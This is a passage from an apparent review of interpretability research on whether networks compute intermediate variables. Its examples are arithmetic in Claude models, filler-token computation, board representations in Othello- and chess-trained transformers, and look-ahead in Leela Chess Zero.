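The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. One is a table of astronomical observations in which a period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995.

For the citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation gives only the volume number, so the model had to infer the journal's founding year. The result is good evidence of recombination, because the model applies arithmetic to knowledge about journals.

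Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In its graph for "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as the answer, but features that recognise a longer expression help route the 9 into the multiplication, which gives 27. The graph only suggests this, while the swaps on Sonnet test the same kind of step directly.

### A bag of heuristics?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It classifies individual neurons by the narrow rules they follow, such as responding to results in a certain range or with certain digits. For instance, one neuron mainly promotes the outputs 5, 05 and 005. On this view, many rough rules each add to the scores of some numbers, and the right answer gets the highest total because most of the rules raise its score. If this were the whole mechanism, arithmetic would be another sum of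 fixed lists.

Ameisen and colleagues accept much of this account. Many of the features they found in Haiku follow rules of this kind and promote matching outputs directly. Almost none represent the complete sum until the very last layers. But they also found that the rules build on one another. Features for the inputs activate the table entries, which activate features for properties of the sum. They found these connections both in the graph for 36 + 59 and in the transcoder's weights across the whole set of sums.

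They also see similarities with the "Clock" algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, in which a model represents a number by its size and by its remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, calculates with each separately, and combines the results at the end. This is a tidier description of roughly the same process, so the dispute is partly about how orderly a process has to be to count as an algorithm.

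For intermediate variables, it matters more whether the heuristics only contribute directly to the output or also supply values to later steps. Direct contributions could explain the last step of 36 + 59, but they don't explain the longer expression well. The model has to have 21 in some form before it can double it, and replacing 21 with 63 produced the answer for a doubled 63. Heuristics may well produce the 21. Heuristics and intermediate variables are compatible if models use rough rules within a step and pass the result on to the next.

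### Values spread over dots

A model can also hold intermediate values at positions where the text is unrelated to the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When the model also had to think about citrus fruits, fruit words and the computed answer rarely appeared at the same position.

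Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for such values in filler, the meaningless text that raised two-hop accuracy in the January test. They placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of task:

- adding a given number to a recalled one, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93
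- adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- naming a letter in an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
- solving a chain of equations with invented variable names, where the model has to compute every middle value.

They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers, subtracted the average over all examples and added up the scores. On questions the models answered correctly, the intermediate values were among the top two decoded tokens in 35–85% of cases, depending on the task and model. The lowest figure was for DeepSeek on sums of two recalled numbers, where both numbers had to be in the top two. DeepSeek's figure for the middle variable in the equations was 82%. No training text gives that variable's value as a fact, so the model must have computed it.

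When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers, the first was consistently easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones, while the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so these errors seem to come from combining the numbers rather than recalling them.

Brauer and colleagues compared this layout with ordinary answers and written reasoning on the equations. Without filler, the values formed one after another through the layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they formed in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written. The comparison is visual and covers a single task, but it fits the earlier point that filler gives the network more room to work in parallel without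 adding layers.

Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the models use the information stored at the dots. They paired questions that added the same given number to different facts. They then copied the stored information that attention reads at the filler positions from the first question into the second, leaving the rest unchanged. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the second question's ranking, and it came first in 13% of cases. In the same test on the equations, the first question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place but came first in only 6% of cases. Low rates are unsurprising because the model could still read the second question.

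A finer test used sums of two recalled numbers, with pairs of questions that differed only in the first number. Copying the whole filler region from one question to the other moved the first question's answer up 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable moved it up 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up 12 and never put it first. So the information that affected the answer was mostly at the positions where the logit lens could read the number. Copying moves everything stored at a position, so we can't tell from this test whether the number alone was responsible. Swapping only the number's direction at those 12 positions would be more selective.

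## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

Like the invented facts described earlier, a board game lets researchers control everything in the training set. It also gives them an obvious intermediate variable to look for, the board position, which a short program can compute from any list of moves.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Trapped discs change colour, so a square can switch between black and white many times in one game.

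In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can play on. Each token starts as a random vector, so the network begins training with no information about which squares are neighbours, or even that there is a board.

The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

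To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on 20 million of the remaining games predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have memorised.

Li and colleagues note that different lists of moves can produce the same board, so some of the test boards may have come up in training. But the network's input is only moves, so it would have to work out something like the board before it could match an unfamiliar list to a familiar board. The test therefore rules out a stored list of games, but not a large set of statistical rules about which moves tend to follow which.

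### Reading the board and changing one square

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer of their own were wrong only 1.7% of the time at layer 7, but 26.2% of the time on an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. If the probes had been computing the board from the moves themselves, they should have done much better on the untrained network.

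They then edited the board. They chose one disc, changed its colour in the target board $B'$, and adjusted the activation $x$ in small steps until the probe $p$ read the new board:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the target, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They edited only the vector at the last move, at layer 4 and every later layer. A single edit tends not to last, because later layers still use unedited information about the game. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after further edits. Wang and Reid had the same difficulty with swaps in looped transformers.

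If the network uses the board, its predictions after the edit should fit the new position. Li and colleagues took the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves in that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, they found an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors is about one illegal move per 17 positions.

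Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the network can't have learned from any game which moves are legal on these boards. A machine like Block's, which stores a reply for each possible game, would have no entry for them.

### "Mine" and "yours"

A probe with a hidden layer could compute part of the board state itself instead of just reading it from the network's activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler code by labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white.

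The labels matter because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later. If the network has a direction for "mine", that direction corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so no single direction can represent "black" throughout the game. A more complex probe can combine the direction with whose turn it is, which is presumably how the earlier probes succeeded. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to predict each disc's color, while the network's simple representation of the board distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

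With the right labels, an edit takes one addition. Nanda and colleagues added the direction $v$ for the new state of a square to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

They changed the colour of discs, as Li and colleagues had done, and also erased discs altogether.

| Edit | Errors per position without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour, nonlinear probe, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
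| Change a colour, nonlinear probe, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a colour, vector addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, vector addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Millière and Buckner conclude that these edits confirm the causal role of the board representation. The main alternative explanation, which also complicated the country swaps, is that the edit gives the network a fixed push towards particular outputs. That explanation fits these results poorly, because the direction for "E6 is mine" is the same in every position, but the moves that become legal when E6 changes hands depend on the discs around it. A fixed push could not match the new legal moves so closely across 1,000 different positions.

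The three states of a square differ in how much inference they require. Detecting an empty square is close to copying the input, because the network only has to check that nobody has played there. Attention in the first layer is enough for this. After it, and before any feedforward processing, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Telling "mine" from "yours" takes more inference, because the list of moves doesn't record which discs have changed colour. Nanda and colleagues found a further direction for discs that the latest move has just flipped. Subtracting it reduced prediction errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per position, measured against a board without the flip.

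Others have repeated the basic results. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports near-perfect edits with linear probes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network. Researchers have found similar board representations in chess-playing networks.

The 64 squares with three states each give 192 directions, which could be 192 unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that they have a common structure. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f$ for each of the three states, and treats the board as a sum of pairings:

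$$B = \sum_{s} r_s\, f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

where $y(s)$ is the state of square $s$. This probe was 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Replacing the state vector for one or several squares changed the predicted moves as expected, with almost no errors. Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for each position, so the error counts are somewhat flattering. Still, a code that pairs any square with any state would help to explain why edits work even on boards that can't occur.

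### Squares that act together

Whether a move is legal depends on several squares, and the effect of changing one disc can depend on the others. Suppose a player wants to play on an empty square with two discs in a row to its right. If the nearer disc is "yours" and the farther one is "mine", the move traps the nearer disc and is legal. Changing the farther disc to "yours" makes the move illegal, assuming the next square along is empty. If the nearer disc is "mine", the move traps nothing, and changing the farther disc makes no difference.

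A network could imitate this one case by adding a fixed score for each disc and predicting the move only if the total is high enough. That stops working when there is a second direction. Here the same empty square also has two discs below it, with empty squares beyond both pairs and no discs in any other direction:

| Board | Right, nearer | Right, farther | Below, nearer | Below, farther | Legal? |
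|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yours | mine | mine | yours | Yes, to the right |
| 2 | mine | yours | yours | mine | Yes, below |
| 3 | yours | yours | yours | yours | No |
| 4 | mine | mine | mine | mine | No |

Each disc is "mine" once and "yours" once across boards 1 and 2, and likewise across boards 3 and 4. If each disc's state added a fixed amount to the move's score, the scores on the two legal boards would have the same total as the scores on the two illegal ones. The move therefore couldn't score above some threshold on both legal boards and below it on both illegal ones. The same limit would apply to the move's lead over another move that is illegal on all four boards, because that lead would also be a sum of fixed amounts.

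So a network that added fixed scores for the squares could not get all four boards right. Othello positions often have more than one direction to consider, so such a network should make far more mistakes than Othello-GPT does.

The effect of editing a square's state inside the network also depends on discs elsewhere on the board. Li and colleagues changed the network's representation of each square in turn and measured how much less likely the top predicted move became. In the version trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. When a move was legal in two directions, an edit that blocked one of them did not cancel the prediction.

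In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons responsible. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, such a tree fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Many respond to a combination, such as a blank square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's piece and then one of the player's own.

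They then switched off the neurons for one line of squares. For moves to squares outside the central area of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its normal value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons evidently help to detect particular combinations. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its normal probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

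### One list of moves, two sets of rules

In ordinary Othello, a list of moves leads to exactly one board, which makes it hard to separate the board from the moves. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) separated them by training single networks on games played under more than one set of rules. In one variant, a move that traps a long line of discs flips only the two at the ends. Many lists of moves are legal under both the ordinary rules and this variant but lead to different boards.

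To predict well, the network has to track both where the discs are and which game the moves probably come from. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy. The directions for the squares worked across games, so a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as a probe trained on that game.

Chawla and colleagues then changed the network's representation of which game was being played. They used lists of moves that fitted both ordinary Othello and the variant, and looked only at next moves that are legal in exactly one of them. Without steering, moves legal in ordinary Othello got 48% of the probability on these moves. Steering a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and steering them towards the variant lowered it to 1%. Steering a different attention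 head in layer 5, as a control, had no effect.

The position determines which moves are legal in only one game, so the steering can't work by making the same few squares more likely every time. The state for the game must combine with information about the board. This shows interaction more clearly than the France prompts do, because there the question might have contributed its own list of likely answers.

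Another variant is much less like ordinary Othello. Players may place a disc next to any of their own discs, and they remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Long lists of moves that are legal in both games almost never come from the variant, and on these lists a probe for the variant's board was only 67% accurate at layer 5. Adding a direction for the variant at layer 2 raised the probe's accuracy to 77%.

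Here, changing one internal state altered another, which meets the interaction criterion in its most literal sense. The effect is modest, though, and some of it has a simpler possible explanation. The added direction might encode general features of boards in the variant, such as more empty squares, and so improve the probe's accuracy without causing the network to recompute the position.

### Many local rules and a late shortcut

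The network may work out the board with many local rules instead of one general procedure. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a neuron in an early layer roughly follows this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a good guess, but it ignores who owned B4 and C4 before the move, so other components have to correct it when it is wrong. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves without following rules of this kind. Like Haiku's rough rules for addition, the local rules describe how the network computes an intermediate variable, so they are not evidence against one. An eight-layer network also seems to have no clear alternative. Nanda and colleagues note that the obvious procedure, updating the board after each move, would need as many layers as the longest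 game has moves, which is 60. However, a collection of local rules can have gaps where a general procedure would not, which could limit how far the ability extends.

The board representation also doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the logit lens gave exactly the right set of legal moves. Early in a game, the board was usually correct at an earlier layer, but from about the 30th move, the set of legal moves was increasingly often correct before the board was. The results were similar when they required the probe to read only 90% of the board correctly, or only the squares that made each move legal.

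If the network has its answer before it has computed the board, the answer can't have come from the board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may use a simpler test, such as whether an empty square has neighbours of the right kind. Yet edits to the board representation still worked after move 30, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. The network seems to use both the board and a shortcut, as Haiku used both Texas and the direct link from Dallas to Austin. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it might instead start with the shortcut's answer and correct it in later layers.

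The network is also least reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes also became less accurate towards the end. The network may fail to keep track of the board at that stage, or it may not need to.

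### Larger models and human games

Othello-GPT is tiny by current standards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text did not help, and with small amounts of Othello data it often made the models worse.

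Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal vectors. They learned a linear map from one model's final layer to another's and measured how similar the vectors became. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the pair of models and the data. They regard this as much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

Similarity between the models' vectors is probably weaker evidence that they compute the board. The models in this comparison had seen only 20,000 games, and at that stage they still made illegal predictions 15–18% of the time on championship games and 27–38% on random ones. Their vectors may therefore be similar because of something simpler than the board, such as which squares players have used and how far the game has gone. Similarity also can't show that a model uses what its vectors contain. The experiment is useful mainly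 for showing that several kinds of transformer can learn the rules almost perfectly from lists of moves.

Even a very low rate of illegal moves can be misleading. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is almost never full. Legal moves are much harder to guess in Othello, where the untrained network has an error rate of 93%. But the example explains why Vafa and colleagues prefer to test whether a network accepts the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board, as it should if it tracks the board.

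According to Cao and colleagues, the network trained on random games treats lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position, but the one trained on championship games accepts a next move after one such list and rejects it after another. If someone replaces even a small fraction of the championship network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produces contain illegal moves.

Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can rely on memorised patterns and still predict legal moves almost perfectly, with a board that can be read from its activations almost perfectly too. The championship network isn't a good example of this, because in the version that Li and colleagues trained, 5% of top predictions were illegal and their best probe misread more than 9% of squares. The effects of editing single squares in this network's board are also harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues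 mapped which squares affected its predictions, many squares with no bearing on legality had large effects, perhaps because strong players choose moves for reasons that involve the whole board.

The two networks have the same architecture but were trained on different games. Random play reaches a huge variety of positions, so memorizing common sequences helps little. Experts repeat popular openings and avoid bad moves, so a network can predict much of their play from familiar patterns. The championship set was also more than a hundred times smaller, and these experiments don't show which difference matters more. Training a network of the same design on millions of expert games would help separate the effect of playing style from that of dataset size.

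## Chess networks that represent the position and future moves

The weaker results on championship Othello may have been due to the small training set. Chess has billions of recorded games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers on 16 million games between people, about 120 times as many as in the Othello championship set.

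The networks learned to predict game records, which start like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, and had no other information about chess. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won most of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying stored games.

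Linear probes read the contents of each square (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this representation of the board, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the direction representing that piece from the residual stream, without changing the game record. Judged against a board without that piece, 40.5% of the network's moves were legal before the edit and 92.0% after it.

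Merely discouraging moves by that piece could account for much of this gain, but it would not free the piece's square for other pieces. The edit also cut the share of moves that were legal on the real board from 99.9% to 85.4%, so at least 6.6% of the moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto its square.

### Estimating how good the players are

Under the rules of chess, the list of moves determines the position but not the players' skill. A beginner can copy a good opening and a master can play badly, so players of very different strength can make the same moves. The network can therefore only estimate skill from the moves. The estimate is useful for predicting the next move because weak and strong players tend to play differently.

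Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. This test excluded players rated in between, who make up most of the data. Predictions of the rating itself were fairly rough, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

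For the intervention, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a skill vector. The table gives the larger network's win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting, over 5,000 games per condition:

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
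| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill, so the network was probably continuing them as weak players would. Adding the skill vector restored much of the network's strength, which means it was already able to play better.

The improvements are more informative than the declines, because almost any damage to the network could cause a decline. A good move in one position can be a blunder in another, so always favouring the same moves could hardly raise the win rate over thousands of games. The network must therefore combine the skill state with information about the position.

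*Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a chess transformer that takes a skill level as a setting. Probes trained at one skill level identify 172 chess concepts at other levels almost as accurately as at their own (95.6% compared with 96.0%). The setting apparently changes what the network does with a position more than how it represents the position. This fits Karvonen's suggestion that his chess network tracks the board and estimates skill in parallel, then uses the skill estimate to select a move in the last layers.

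### Illegal moves despite a readable board

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) challenge the claim that chess networks use their internal representations of the board. They trained 24 networks, some on Karvonen's data, and played them against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. A standard network trained on 16 million human games almost never made illegal moves in ordinary play. Against this opponent, it eventually made one in just under 40% of games that began with a familiar opening and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

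A different opponent, which chose moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible, was much less successful at provoking illegal moves. Most of the illegal moves it did provoke were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board representation plays no causal role in most of their networks.

However, their probes read only the last layer, where a network may have finished using its board representation. Karvonen's edits to single layers of an 8-layer network suggest that this happens. Editing the best middle layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the edited board, while editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly more than the 41.0% with no edit. The attacks are better evidence that the network uses its board representation unreliably, since it can represent the position correctly and still make an illegal move.

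### Looking for future moves in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its 15-layer transformer without the search. This network receives the current position and outputs a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. Each of its 64 token positions corresponds to a square of the board, and attention can pass information between squares in either direction. The researchers looked for representations of the moves that should come later, because the input contains the current board but not those moves.

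Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved but a much smaller network found difficult, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first and third moves belong to the player solving the puzzle.

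In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The knight sacrifice is good only because of the rook move that follows.

To find where Leela stores the relevant information, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, in this case at h6, that made the winning move bad. They selected changes that barely affected the smaller network's output. They then patched vectors from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square and layer at a time.

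In an early layer, copying the vector at h6 weakened the network's preference for the knight move the most, as expected, since the boards differ there. In a middle layer, copying the vector at h4, where the rook will land, had the largest effect, and in a late layer, copying the one at g6 did. So information about a square needed two turns later affects the current choice before the network selects the knight move.

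The same sequence appeared in the average across the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a drop in the log odds of the right move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In layer 10, copying the vector at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the vector at the most important of the 61 uninvolved squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

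### From the rook's square back to the knight's

Leela scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Information at h4 therefore has to reach the squares of the knight move. One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a probability falling from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

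Other heads follow the way a particular type of piece moves. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed, except back to the square it came from. This should hide what the rook would do after it arrived. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces at the same square had little effect.

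A probe could also predict the third move's landing square by comparing the vector at each square with the one at the first move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network. Such high accuracy was possible only because the researchers had selected puzzles with one clear line of play.

The filtering also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections. The evidence is therefore strongest for positions like the one with the knight.

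### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's had only a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than on an untrained network, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

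The effects depended on which moves shared a landing square. They were strongest when the opponent captured on the square where a piece had just landed and the player's next move went to a different square, as in the knight puzzle. L12H12 responded to this pattern in much the same way at moves 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, which suggests that the network uses one mechanism at several distances. The head also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.

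Cruz then chose 609 puzzles in which Leela's probability was split mainly between two first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network therefore represents something about the future of both lines. This doesn't show that it compares them in any elaborate way, because the probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of one leading move tends to raise that of the other.

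In a newer Leela network, competing moves seem to depend on largely separate computations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identified the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network clearly preferred one move.

This network solved 99.6% of puzzles with a mate in one and 70.7% of those with a mate in five, which takes nine moves counting the opponent's replies. That is longer than the seven moves that Cruz could detect in the older network. But a player can find a strong first move without seeing the whole line, so these scores don't establish how far ahead the newer network looks.

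### Finding the right move and not playing it

Leela sometimes favours the right move in a middle layer and then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied a version of the logit lens to every layer and found 8,648 puzzles where this happens (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). Most of the solutions began with a forceful move, such as a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of cases the network replaced it with a quiet one.

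The right move could have ranked first in one of the many layers by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles. They found similar but somewhat weaker effects. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network apparently represented the later move and used it to support the right first move, but something else outweighed that support.

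Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to favor safe play, so they changed its activations at layer 13 to make it less responsive to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also ran the search that the network was trained to imitate. The search gave the right moves 93.1% of the weight on average, so the error came from the network rather than its training target.

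Lin, Jin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a feature that detected White's pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%.

Unusual positions reveal a different weakness. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer on positions from ordinary games. They excluded positions with extra pieces of one kind, such as three white queens, and positions where one player had two bishops on same-coloured squares. The network receives the board position directly as input and can choose illegal moves.

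| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded features | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Invented boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network recombines the rules of movement well and can solve many puzzles of a kind it never saw in training. On the invented boards, its moves are far worse, and only 13.8% of them were among Stockfish's top ten. This figure probably overstates the decline, because a player with 15 knights may have many winning moves.

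### A familiar pattern or a derived consequence?

Leela has trained on a huge number of games in which the same combinations of moves recur. It might recognise a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4 as a single familiar pattern. Information about the pattern could be stored at both squares, with L12H12 connecting them. Patching h4 would then affect the choice of move, and a probe could predict the rook move, even if the network never computed what follows the knight move.

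Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Networks of this kind do learn tactical patterns. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features for forks and pins, two common ways of attacking several pieces at once. These features are most active on the squares involved.

Blocking the attention heads for the piece that will move greatly impaired the network's performance, while blocking other pieces' heads at the same square had little effect. This is the best evidence against the idea that the network recognises the whole combination at once, because it would then have little need to work out what a rook on h4 could attack. The network seems to apply its general knowledge of how a piece moves to a square the piece hasn't reached yet.

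In the position with the mate on h7, the capture works because Black's rook does not defend that square. Lin, Jin and colleagues copied a feature that marks squares covered by the opponent's rook from g7 to h7, so that the pawn on h7 would appear defended. Several features for a queen attack on h7 switched off, and the probability of the capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. So whether the network favours the mate depends partly on whether it represents the square as defended, and not only on recognising a typical mating position. This is a single position, though, and a mate in one doesn't test whether the network represents later moves.

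The evidence that the network derives one move from the other doesn't establish a role for the opponent's reply. The rook move gives mate only after the pawn has captured on g6, so the derivation should involve that capture. Probes can decode the opponent's moves, but Cruz found no type of puzzle in which patching a separate square for the opponent's reply had a significant direct effect. The replies may be too obvious to matter in these puzzles, or the network may connect the player's own moves without using the reply as an intermediate step.

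Perhaps the network recognises short patterns, works out some of their consequences with its piece-movement heads, and links them into longer lines. L12H12's similar behaviour at different distances fits this account, which would involve much more than looking up memorised combinations. Researchers could test this more directly by replacing the represented rook move with a different third move. If the account is right, the network should then choose the first move that prepares the new third move. Experiments on future moves have mostly made the network less likely to choose the right first move, and have not made it choose a new one that researchers predicted in advance.

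## How far the cases satisfy the interaction criterion

The table compares the main groups of experiments on the four requirements set out at the start. In the stricter sense of "interaction" used here, one internal state has to change what another does. It isn't enough for both to add separate scores to the same answer.

| Case | Inference | Use | Interaction | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
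| Two-hop questions, answers only | Not shown: no look inside | Not shown: no look inside | Not shown: no look inside | Shown: Nadia to Odersky, Tesla to radon |
| Bridge entities in open models | Shown: unnamed entities are readable | Partly shown: some swaps work, but shortcuts remain | Not shown: sums could explain it | Partly shown: filters remove only some shortcuts |
| Small networks, invented facts | Shown: the question omits the bridge | Shown: a copied vector redirects other questions | Partly shown: accuracy is high for a plain sum | Shown: new chains of practised facts |
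| Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Shown: the prompt omits Texas | Shown: California leads to Sacramento | Partly shown: clear only for a word in the prompt | Partly shown: some places need strong activation |
| Concept swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shown: spider, line length | Shown: answers follow the swap | Partly shown: one swap, several answers | Partly shown: first letter of a line's length |
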